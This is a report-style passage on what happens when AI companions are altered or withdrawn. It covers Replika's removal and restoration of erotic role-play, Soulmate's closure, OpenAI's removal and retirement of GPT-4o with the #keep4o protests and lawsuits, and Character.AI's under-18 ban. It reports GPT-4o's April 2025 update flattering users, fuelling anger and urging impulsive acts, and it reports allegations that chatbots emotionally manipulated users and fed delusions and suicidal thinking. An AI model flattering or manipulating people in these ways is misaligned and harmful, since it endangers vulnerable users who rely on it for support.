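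Even then, a fault might come to light only after the maker had gone. Moxie Robots says many customers have reported ageing batteries, which cannot be replaced. So far this is an inconvenience, but it is unclear who would recall the robots if the batteries began to overheat. Embodied has shut down, and Moxie Robots disclaims liability for terms that Embodied agreed to. Moxie Robots could contact its own subscribers, but families using OpenMoxie would have to hear about the danger from a forum or the news and then decide for themselves whether to unplug the robot.

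## Replika and Soulmate in 2023: a companion altered and a companion closed

In February 2023 the American company Luka removed sexual role-play from its companion app Replika after an Italian regulator objected to the app's effects on children. Seven weeks later Luka restored the feature for existing users. In September another companion app, Soulmate, closed. The makers of Aibo, Jibo and Moxie ended support for commercial reasons, but Luka seems to have made its change for safety, so Replika is a more direct test of whether attached users can undo a safety measure. Soulmate's users had no such chance, because the service shut down about a week after the announcement.

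### The Italian order and the update

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante privacy, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. A chatbot can't reply without processing what people write to it, so the order amounted to a temporary ban. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (Garante privacy, 2023), cited press tests in which the app had given replies unsuitable for children. The authority also found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and that the app carried on even when a user said outright that they were under age. It was concerned about adults too, because Luka advertised Replika as a way to lift people's mood and calm their anxiety, which the authority thought could increase the risk to emotionally fragile users.

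Luka blocked Replika in Italy. The order applied only there and did not mention removing erotic role-play, but at about the same time Luka removed the feature worldwide without warning users. It had let subscribers flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companions. According to De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, a companion that used to respond in kind now answered, "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. Many wrote on Reddit that they felt rejected or heartbroken, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

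On 24 March Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to the earlier version of their companion, with erotic role-play.

### Legal, safety and commercial motives

The law explains the block in Italy, where Luka faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, but it doesn't explain the change everywhere else. De Freitas and colleagues treat the worldwide removal as a response to the Italian order, and *AI Gossip* (2025) attributes it to concern that children might be exposed to the feature. Both accounts fit the timing. Luka may have wanted to protect children in other countries or expected other regulators to follow Italy, and either would have led to the same update.

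Commercial motives are easier to see in the restoration. Luka made its money from subscriptions at $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, and roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. In the weeks after the removal, hundreds of posts on the Replika forums mentioned refunds. Luka's chief executive said the only way to make up for some users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Sympathy and the wish to keep paying customers were both reasons to restore the companions, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

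A week after the restoration, Luka wrote to the Garante to ask it to lift the ban. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the authority's final decision, summarises the letter. Among its new safeguards, Luka listed a rule limiting sexual conversations to people who were already users on 1 February. It had presented the same arrangement to its users as a restoration. Both descriptions were accurate, since the company had reversed the change for existing users and kept it for new ones.

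The cut-off date made little sense as a way of protecting children. The Garante found that people could join without passing an age check before 2 February, although Luka maintained that its mobile app already had one and that adult content was available only to paying users. Existing users could have sexual conversations again, even though some might have been children who had joined without an age check, but new users, who now had to enter a date of birth, could not. Having to pay probably kept many children from using the feature. Still, Luka gave it back to the people who had lost it, whether or not it knew how old they were, which is what we would expect if it was responding to attachment, or to the revenue that attachment brought in.

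### The Italian case to 2025

Luka made further concessions to get back into Italy. In June 2023 it promised to offer Italians only a free version and a paid version with romantic but no sexual content, and said the payment card would serve as an extra age check. Later that month the Garante agreed to suspend the ban on certain conditions, including an age check on every registration page and a "cooling-off period" so that a child the app had turned away could not just enter a different date of birth. In July Luka told the Garante that it had met the conditions.

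When the Garante closed the case in April 2025, it concluded that Luka had broken European data protection law because, as of February 2023, the company had not identified a legal basis for each use of people's data, had given users inadequate information and had not checked their ages. The Garante's press release of May 2025 reported a €5 million fine and announced a second inquiry, into how Luka trained its model. Luka's appeal was still pending at the time.

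The authority had also tested the age checks that Luka had added since the ban, and it found several ways round them:

- After registering with a false date of birth, a child could enter the real one in the profile settings and keep access.
- A user whom the app had turned away could try again at once in a private browsing window with a different email address.
- The app asked users to confirm their age during a conversation only if they stated unambiguously that they were under 18.

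Reports differ on whether Italians can use Replika again. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, writes that the app is still banned in Italy, although the Garante suspended its ban in 2023. If Replika is still unavailable there, Luka may have chosen not to return or may not have met the conditions.

The ban took Replika away from both children and adults in Italy. The worldwide change did less for safety. Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that it was still disabling explicit content for new users, which presumably protected children who joined after the update, but a determined teenager could get past the age checks even two years later. The Garante did not rule on whether erotic role-play was harmful to adults or whether Luka should have restored it, so we can't tell from the fine whether the reversal was unsafe.

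### Anticipated mourning and disappointment

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people grieve when they lose an AI companion, or are only as disappointed as they would be at losing any product they like. In one survey, they asked 120 Replika users to imagine that seven things had ceased to exist: their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, car, game character and voice assistant. Participants first rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be, so that they wouldn't use the later questions about mourning to express ordinary annoyance. They then rated, on a scale up to 100, whether they would mourn the loss and whether life would have less meaning.

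On average, users rated their mourning for Replika at 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The gap between Replika and the brand was 0.57 standard deviations (Cohen's d), slightly above the 0.5 that psychologists usually call a medium effect. Mourning for Replika also exceeded mourning for every other product.

Disappointment followed a different pattern. Users expected to be more disappointed at losing Replika than at losing a voice assistant or a brand, but the differences between Replika and a car or a game character were too small to be statistically reliable. They expected about the same disappointment at losing Replika as at losing their favourite app (both 75), yet they expected to mourn Replika more, which suggests that "mourning" was not just a stronger word for disappointment.

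These numbers have several limitations. A score of 47 for mourning a brand suggests that some participants used the word loosely, so the differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves. Frequency of use explained 17% of the variation in mourning, compared with 6% for the type of item. The comparisons between Replika and each other item did not adjust for frequency of use, so part of what looks like a special bond may reflect the many hours that people spend with a companion. Luka's chief executive had also helped to advertise the survey on Replika's official forums, where the keenest users are likely to be. Finally, participants were predicting how they would feel, which people often do poorly.

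The study that measured how close users felt to Replika has a similar weakness. De Freitas and colleagues also recruited its 101 participants on Reddit. These participants felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to the apps and brands they used, so the researchers suggested that the participants might be more reclusive than most people.

### Reddit posts before and after the update

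The removal of erotic role-play let the researchers study a real loss. They collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Replika forums from January and February 2023. They then used two language-analysis programs to label each post as positive, negative or neutral and to identify its main emotion.

Before 3 February, the forums averaged about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards they averaged 60 positive and 141 negative, an effect size of 1.16, and the total number of posts quadrupled. To rule out a seasonal pattern, the researchers made the same comparison for 2022. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by one point in 2022, an effect size of 1.84. The share also fell around a later Replika update that did not affect intimate features. These effect sizes are very large partly because they compare days rather than people, and an average over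 hundreds of posts varies much less than one person's feelings. They show that the mood of the forums changed sharply and that the update was almost certainly the reason, but they don't measure how badly it affected a typical user.

The posts suggest both grief and consumer anger. Sadness was the most common emotion after the update, at 43 posts a day, but it was not reliably more common than anger, fear or surprise. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that the program had labelled as sad, and judged that 65 expressed sadness explicitly and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion. Posts with phrases such as "I feel alone" or "I want to die" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Any such post is alarming, but mentions of refunds rose much more, from 3 to 321. One user compared the update to taking the guns or the cars out of the video game Grand Theft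 Auto, a comparison that Kenneth Hanson and Hannah Bolthouse used in the title of a 2024 study. This is a complaint about a product, and a reasonable one from somebody who had paid for a year in advance.

It seems likely that some people grieved, others mainly felt cheated, and many felt both. We can't estimate the proportions from the posts, because people who lost interest or didn't mind had little reason to write. The posts also can't show that anyone became clinically depressed. De Freitas pointed out to Boles that the research captures only the language people used.

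The posts contain only a little evidence about compliance. Joyful posts also increased after the update, but many were ironic or nostalgic, and some were about ways to get round the new filter. So at least a few users were trying to evade the restriction, but nobody has counted how many tried or succeeded. Other users did not have to decide whether to comply, because Luka had changed the software on its own servers.

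### The comparison with GPT-5

In 2026 De Freitas and colleagues published an expanded analysis of 54,861 posts, which added the forums' reaction to the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums in the month after its update, and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. The 2024 analysis had found a smaller rise for Replika, so the size of the rise seems to depend on how the posts are selected and classified. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health.

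Replika's users may well have reacted more strongly because they were more attached, but the events differed in other ways that could also explain the reaction. OpenAI had publicised GPT-5 in advance, whereas Luka gave no notice. The Replika update made companions refuse intimacy, which users could easily take as rejection, while the new ChatGPT model reportedly only seemed colder and flattered people less. The ChatGPT forums also have many members who use it for work and had no companion to lose.

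In a more informative comparison within each forum, De Freitas reports that people who described either chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health and a longing to have the old version back. This suggests that attachment matters even among people who went through the same update. But the comparison relies on what people wrote, and someone who calls a chatbot a partner may write more emotionally about everything.

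### Identity discontinuity

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reactions to "identity discontinuity", the perception that a companion is no longer the same individual. They draw on research in which most people gave more weight to moral character and personality than to memory when judging whether someone was still the same person. Researchers have found a similar pattern among the families of people with degenerative brain diseases. A Replika that remembered its user's name and job but now refused affection could therefore seem like a stranger. Users called their changed companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues.

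Two experiments, with 320 and 302 participants, tested this explanation on users of various companion apps. Each participant imagined one update to their own companion, then rated how much they would mourn the original and whether the companion still seemed the same.

| Experiment | What participants imagined | Average mourning score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First | The companion stays the same | 8 |
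| First | It stays the same, and users may go back to the earlier version | 16 |
| First | It becomes cold and rejects them | 51 |
| First | It becomes cold, but users may go back | 39 |
| Second | The companion stays the same | 14 |
| Second | It understands language and emotion better | 21 |
| Second | It can talk to thousands of users and love hundreds of them at once | 40 |

In both experiments, people who thought the companion had become someone else also expected to mourn more. The researchers' statistical model is consistent with the change in identity causing the mourning. But participants answered both sets of questions at the same time, so feeling bereaved could instead make people more inclined to say the companion has gone.

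In the second experiment, participants agreed that the new versions were technically more capable but still mourned the old ones. Even the improvement in language, which did no obvious harm to the relationship, raised the identity discontinuity score from 18 to 46. A safety update may therefore distress users even if it makes nothing technically worse.

Offering a return to the earlier version reduced mourning by about 12 points, an effect size of 0.44, although the score remained well above that of people whose companion hadn't changed. When the companion hadn't changed, the same offer increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference, as De Freitas and colleagues suggest. They recommend that companies consider keeping earlier versions available. This is sensible for an ordinary upgrade, but if the earlier version is the one that harms people, bringing it back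 would reduce their distress while also restoring the danger.

A company could sometimes avoid that choice by making a narrower change. Only subscribers had been able to use Replika's erotic role-play, but people on the free version also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. If they were right, the update altered more than it needed to, and Luka might have been able to block sexual content without changing the companions' personalities. This would not have satisfied people for whom sex was central to the relationship, but it could have spared others a loss that did not improve safety.

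Participants in the experiments didn't learn why the company had updated the app, and in a safety withdrawal the reason for the change is the fact that matters most. We don't know whether they would have mourned less, or been less keen to go back, if they had heard that the old version was encouraging some users to harm themselves. The researchers also measured how people felt about having the option to go back, not how many would have used it.

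### Soulmate's closure

In September 2023, Soulmate's operators gave users about a week's notice that the app would close. Nothing suggests that they thought the app was dangerous. Users lost the whole service, so they could not adjust to a changed companion or look for a way around a filter.

Jaime Banks's study of 58 users is the main source on how people understood the closure. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, users moved between seeing it as the retirement of a piece of technology, the end of a relationship, and a literal death. Some users held digital funerals.

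How a person interprets the loss probably affects what they do next. Someone who thinks an app has been retired can look for another. Someone who sees the loss as a break-up might do the same, or might decide not to. For someone who sees it as a death, building a new companion with the same name may feel like a rescue or a betrayal. These are guesses about behaviour, and users moved between interpretations, so the same person might hold a funeral one day and try to rebuild the companion the next.

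The sample is too small and selective to show how commonly Soulmate users tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere. Users willing to describe the loss to a researcher were probably more attached than most. Those who tried to rebuild their companions may not have succeeded, since they could not take the model that had produced the replies with them.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* counts this vulnerability to closure as a harmful trait in itself, alongside the lack of a natural endpoint for the relationship. A provider that closes an unsafe companion should therefore expect to cause some harm, even when closing it is clearly the right decision.

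### Reversal and migration

Replika's users got part of a restriction reversed in seven weeks. They did so without organised evasion, because Luka still had the earlier version and could switch it back on. Their distress was public, they were threatening to stop paying, and Luka had itself chosen to make the worldwide change. User pressure did not undo what the regulator required in Italy, where Luka faced a legal order and a large fine. Luka kept its block in place there while it restored erotic role-play elsewhere, and then offered to exclude sexual content from the Italian service permanently.

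One case can't establish a rule, and Italy was a small part of Luka's market, so maintaining the block cost Luka little. But if a company is likely to give way when its most attached customers protest, a regulator that wants a restriction to last would do better to order it explicitly. The Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data but left it to decide what to do about erotic role-play elsewhere.

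The way the change happened may also have encouraged users to fight it. They didn't know how long it would last, so they could hope that it was reversible. In the posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues read, that belief was associated with repeated attempts at repair. Luka then restored the old version, which showed users that persistence could work. If the company later has to withdraw something more dangerous, users may be less willing to believe that the decision is final.

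Once Soulmate's servers were off, users had nothing left to campaign for. If the app had been closed for safety reasons, the closure would have fully achieved its immediate aim, because nobody could keep using Soulmate, however attached they were. Whether users were then safer would have depended on where they went. They could move to any other service, including one with weaker protections, and Soulmate's operators could no longer warn them. If many companions share the danger, such as sexual content that children can reach, users may well encounter it again on the next service unless the same rules apply there.

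## GPT-4o: removed, restored and retired

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025 users protested, and the company restored it within days. In February 2026 they protested even more, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision. By then families were suing the company over suicides and delusions that they blamed on the model, so users were trying to keep a companion that other people considered dangerous.

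GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI had built it as a general assistant, but many people used it for friendship or comfort. Four changes affected them:

| Date | What OpenAI did | Kind of change | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users | Safety update | Yes |
| August 2025 | Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 | Model retirement | No, GPT-4o returned within days |
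| September 2025 | Confirmed that ChatGPT could switch sensitive conversations to other models | Safety update | No known reversal |
| February 2026 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again | Model retirement | Yes |

The only change that users got reversed was the one that OpenAI had presented as an upgrade.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's concerns included mental health, risky behaviour and emotional over-reliance. Within three days it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring an earlier version.

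The problem came partly from training the model on user feedback. In reinforcement learning, a set of reward signals scores the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually points to a real mistake, but people also tend to reward responses that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

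The company's tests missed the problem for a similar reason. A small group of users tried the update before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It was also researching emotional reliance, but did not yet use that work to decide whether a model was ready for release. A company that judges a companion by how much people like it may therefore rate a dangerous one highly.

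The rollback did not set off a campaign like the later ones. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, dates the major disputes over access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT to August 2025 and February 2026. People had used the April version for only a few days, so they had little time to grow attached to it. The rollback returned them to a version that OpenAI described as more balanced, although people who later sued the company did not accept that GPT-4o was safe without the April update.

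### Removal and return in August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. At the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Unlike Jibo's farewell message, the eulogy was part of a product presentation, and people about to lose a companion could easily have taken it as mockery.

Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the complaints, and the company restored GPT-4o as a legacy option. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only paying subscribers got it back. Some people with paid accounts still could not use it. One, on a team account, wrote on X, "I lost Solace today," naming their companion.

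OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The word "warmth" suggests the company understood that people missed more than the model's usefulness, though the explanation doesn't mention grief.

Wu reports that OpenAI, in discussing its safety work, also said GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4o in reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". So for about six months the company offered its customers a model it considered worse in this respect. The harm done by restoring GPT-4o depends on how many people were harmed by relying on it and would have been better off with GPT-5, which nobody has measured.

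### What the August protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the first nine days of the protest. Lai collected 1,482 public English-language posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read all the posts, developed ten categories from what people had written, and separately decided which categories applied to each post.

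About 27% of the posts expressed attachment, for example by treating the model as a friend or partner. About 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, or reliance on GPT-4o for work. About 6% expressed both. One person who ran a creative business described the model as a partner and its sudden loss as a "huge blow". Another, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

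The 13% probably overstates how many posts were about practical reliance. Only 55 posts, fewer than 4%, fell into the category for productivity and automation. Most of the rest seem to have come from the "personal relevance" category, which covers feeling valued, validated and understood. Those feelings are closer to companionship than to practical use. But 59% of the posts fitted none of the ten categories, so the study does not show that most protesters were emotionally attached.

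These are also percentages of posts rather than people. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one account wrote 79 posts. The two researchers agreed about 95% of the time, but usually they were agreeing that a category did not apply. Their average Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only about 0.51.

### Loss of choice

Lai suspected that individual complaints had grown into a collective protest because users had lost the ability to choose. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, and most users could not refuse the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one person wrote, and called this a basic right. Psychologists use the term reactance for people's tendency to resist when someone openly takes away a freedom.

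To test the idea, Lai searched the posts for three sets of phrases. Lai used the first to score the strength of complaints about lost choice, from 0 for no mention to 3 for words such as "forced" or "imposed". The second identified claims about rights, consent and having a say, and the third identified the language of friendship, grief and betrayal.

Posts that mentioned lost choice were almost twice as likely to make a claim about rights, at 27.7% compared with 14.9%. They were not reliably more likely to use the language of grief or friendship. The strength of the complaint made a large difference:

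| How strongly the post complained of lost choice | Posts | Share claiming rights | Share using relationship language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As something forced on users | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The result depends heavily on 31 posts, 16 of which claimed rights. Posts that complained explicitly but less forcefully were no more likely than the rest to claim rights. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because writing that a company "forced" a change on someone is already close to saying that it violated their rights. Every post carried a protest hashtag, so the study can't show what turned a private complaint into a public one. Lai accordingly describes the results as associations and the threshold as suggestive.

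The explanation is still plausible, and if it is correct, safety withdrawals would be harder. A company that upgrades a product can calm users by letting them keep the old version. If the old version is dangerous, the company has to remove that choice, which may provoke this kind of resistance. It can still let users choose other things, such as which replacement to use or when to move within a short period.

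### Routing and the first lawsuits

OpenAI did more to restrict emotional use of GPT-4o after restoring the model. On 2 September 2025 it announced a system that could pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch might happen mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional. A user who chose GPT-4o for comfort could therefore get replies from a different model when they were upset.

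This safety measure was much narrower than removing GPT-4o, since people could still use the model for everything else. But it changed the part of the relationship that mattered most to people who turned to the companion for comfort. In Wu's collection of #keep4o posts, 21% of those that made a specific demand opposed routing, filters or similar interference with the model's behaviour. Wu's detailed chronology includes no sign that OpenAI withdrew the system in response.

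In November 2025 the Associated Press reported seven new lawsuits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs said that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems. They accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one suit in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused the mental illness and suicide of Zane Shamblin, who was 23.

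On 6 November, the day the lawyers filed Shamblin's case, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. The employee later deleted the post. It expressed a safety concern in a way that was hurtful to people who thought of the model as a friend, and made it harder for them to believe that the company had their welfare in mind.

### The campaigners' case

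Many campaigners say that the dispute is mainly about how OpenAI treats its users. Wu, an independent researcher, gives the best evidence for this in a study of 61,846 original #keep4o posts, written in 38 languages and published by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu wrote the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts into them.

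About 27,600 of the posts contained a specific demand. The most common, in 46% of them, was for accountability, which meant that OpenAI should explain major changes, respond to people's concerns and take responsibility for the effects. In 42%, people demanded that OpenAI restore or keep access. People wanted more control over which model they used in around 20%, and asked for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1%.

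About 37% of the posts that gave a reason mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship with GPT-4o, the most common kind of reason. The way the model talked came next at 31%, followed by users' rights at 29% and the lack of an adequate replacement at 28%. Most of these posts gave two reasons, so the percentages overlap.

Of the posts demanding accountability, 38% appealed to users' rights and only 9% to trust or the relationship. Posts asking for access appealed to the relationship more often, at 25%. This supports the campaigners' claim that accountability is a demand in its own right. It doesn't rule out attachment as a reason for joining the campaign, since a person who misses a companion may prefer to argue in public from principles that strangers share.

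Wu's figures are provisional. So far, only the model's coding of reasons had been checked, in a sample of 200 posts, and a human coder's agreement with the majority of five models ranged from moderate to good for the main categories. The figures on demands, including the 46% for accountability, had not yet been checked in this way. As in Lai's study, a fairly small group did much of the posting, with an average of almost ten posts per account.

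### Attachment as a way to dismiss people

In about 13% of the posts that made demands, people objected to stigma, rejecting descriptions of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional and of their campaign as spam from fake accounts. Calling someone "attached" can also be stigmatizing, because it treats their argument as a symptom.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which tested claims about the newer models' empathy, comes close to doing this when it suggests that theories of attachment can explain #keep4o as grief over a replaced model rather than "a rational assessment of capability loss". But a grieving person can also assess a product correctly. Those who complained that OpenAI had given too little notice in August had a reasonable point, and OpenAI acknowledged that some users had needed more time.

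The same paper cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence people so strongly that they oppose its removal. If so, what makes a companion unsafe would also partly explain its popular support. The April update lends some support to this worry, because users' ratings had helped make the model more sycophantic. But Lai and Wu studied public posts rather than conversations with GPT-4o, so they can't show whether the model encouraged anyone to campaign for it.

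A company can take account of both concerns by judging users' complaints on their merits and assessing the danger on separate evidence. A companion may be unsafe even if many users are devoted to it, and those users may still be right about how the company behaved.

### Petitions, replies and rebuilt companions

The campaigners mostly lobbied in ordinary ways, by circulating petitions, describing their experiences and trying to keep the hashtag visible. In the August posts that Lai collected, 39% of the replies went to Altman's account. This was not a failure of compliance, since the campaigners were asking OpenAI to restore the model, not secretly using it. Neither Lai nor Wu counted cancelled subscriptions, so their studies don't show how much money the protest might have cost OpenAI.

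Few of the posts were about moving a companion to another service, and only 2.3% of those that Wu's model could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Lai suggests that many people thought their companion was inseparable from GPT-4o, so rebuilding it elsewhere made no sense to them and all they could do was put pressure on OpenAI. This may be true of the campaigners, but people who had successfully moved had less reason to keep posting under #keep4o. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read at least one post by a user who had moved a companion from GPT to another service.

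Users could also keep using GPT-4o outside ChatGPT. When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept versions available through its API, which lets programmers use a model in their own software. Someone with enough technical skill could connect a chat program to the API and supply the old persona's instructions and saved memories.

The result might not have been quite the same companion. The API version chatgpt-4o-latest had followed the model used in ChatGPT, but OpenAI removed it on 17 February, four days after the retirement. When Wu wrote in August 2026, the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. It was older than the GPT-4o that users had tried to save the previous summer, and could have behaved differently even with the same instructions.

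The withdrawal was also incomplete because GPT-4o remained available through the API. If OpenAI had concluded that the model was too dangerous for anyone to use as a companion, this would have been a serious gap. The most determined users could have continued without ChatGPT's safety features, unless the programs they used had equivalents.

### Why the second removal held

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o about two weeks later. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day and that most usage had moved to its newer models. It had used the August feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits or emotional reliance in the notice.

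The 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o's following look smaller than it was. Free users could not choose the model after August 2025, so its share among users who could was presumably higher. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. The figure also does not measure how much those people relied on the model, and a companion that a few people depend on heavily can have the same usage rate as an unpopular feature.

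Still, the February retirement affected a much smaller part of OpenAI's business than the August removal had. The August removal changed ChatGPT for most of its users at once, including people who wanted GPT-4o for writing or disliked GPT-5 for other reasons. By February, many of them had probably got used to the newer models. The people still using GPT-4o were more likely to be those who would accept no replacement.

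Posting under #keep4o reached its highest level around the February retirement, above the peak of the previous August, but OpenAI still retired the model, so the volume of protest can't explain the different outcomes. It probably mattered more that OpenAI had less to lose in February and could say it had already responded to the complaints.

Advance notice may have helped too. People had two weeks to prepare, and legacy access had given them six months to try the alternatives. But everyone who had been through the first removal knew that protest could work, and the record number of posts suggests that OpenAI's reversal in August encouraged some of them to try again in February, when the company refused.

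The legal position had also changed. In early February, a judge had agreed to coordinate twelve of the lawsuits, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Restoring the model a second time while those cases were pending could have made OpenAI look indifferent to the alleged danger. This may have made the company more determined to keep the model retired, although it has not given this as a reason.

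All of these changed between August and February, so we can't tell which led to the different outcome. It's also possible that none was needed and that OpenAI had decided to put up with the complaints this time.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 was one of the two models that the company said it had shaped around feedback from GPT-4o's users. Anyone who had rebuilt a companion on GPT-5.1 had to start again.

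### The lawsuits to December 2026

The litigation has grown since GPT-4o's retirement. The twelve cases became the core of a joint proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the plaintiffs all claim GPT-4o is a defective product. By 1 December 2026, the proceeding covered 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

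A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, under which a company may have to pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so these rules don't apply. The families reply that the company chose to design for emotional intimacy at the expense of safety, and that this choice is a defect. If courts accept that argument, the warmth that made people want to keep GPT-4o could count as evidence of a defect.

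A separate federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI argued that the suit should be dismissed because the family was already suing it in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

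Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users and made them dependent.

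These claims are still allegations. It will be hard to prove that a chatbot caused a particular suicide, because people in despair may turn to it for the same reasons that put them at risk. ChatGPT has so many users that some would have died by suicide whatever it told them. Chat logs record what the model wrote, but courts will also have to consider what would have happened without it. If the plaintiffs show that GPT-4o was dangerous, the decision to restore it in August 2025 will look much more serious than an over-generous response to customers.

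A recent case suggests that retiring GPT-4o may not have ended the danger. Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and failed to end them when he began to express suicidal thoughts in late March. OpenAI had already retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT by then, so he was almost certainly talking to a newer model. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed the suit with another legal group, nevertheless expects the suit to join the proceeding over GPT-4o. If the allegations are true, people who gave up GPT-4o for its successors may have lost a companion without becoming much safer.

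## Character.AI: the ban on under-18s and the bankruptcy sale

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots but kept the chatbots running for adults. This was a narrower step than OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, which removed the model for all ChatGPT users. Character.AI said it was acting for safety, and it kept the ban when young users protested. Less than a year after the ban, the company filed for bankruptcy, and in December 2026 it chose a buyer that plans to keep the service running.

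### The death of Sewell Setzer and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after falling in love with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that year, alleging that it had used an emotionally manipulative chatbot to draw him into a sexually exploitative relationship, and that this had reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*).

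Setzer had spent days on end confiding in the chatbot, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*. When his mother took away his phone because he had misbehaved at school, he became despondent. After his death, she came to see this as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. If she is right, both keeping the companion and suddenly losing it were dangerous. One case can't separate those two effects or rule out other causes, but it gives companies reason to be careful about how they cut children off.

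Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI settled several families' lawsuits in January 2026. Garcia's case was dismissed that October. Because of the settlement, there was no trial to establish whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death. The ban came before the settlements, so they can't explain it, although the risk of losing in court may have played a part.

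### Four weeks from announcement to ban

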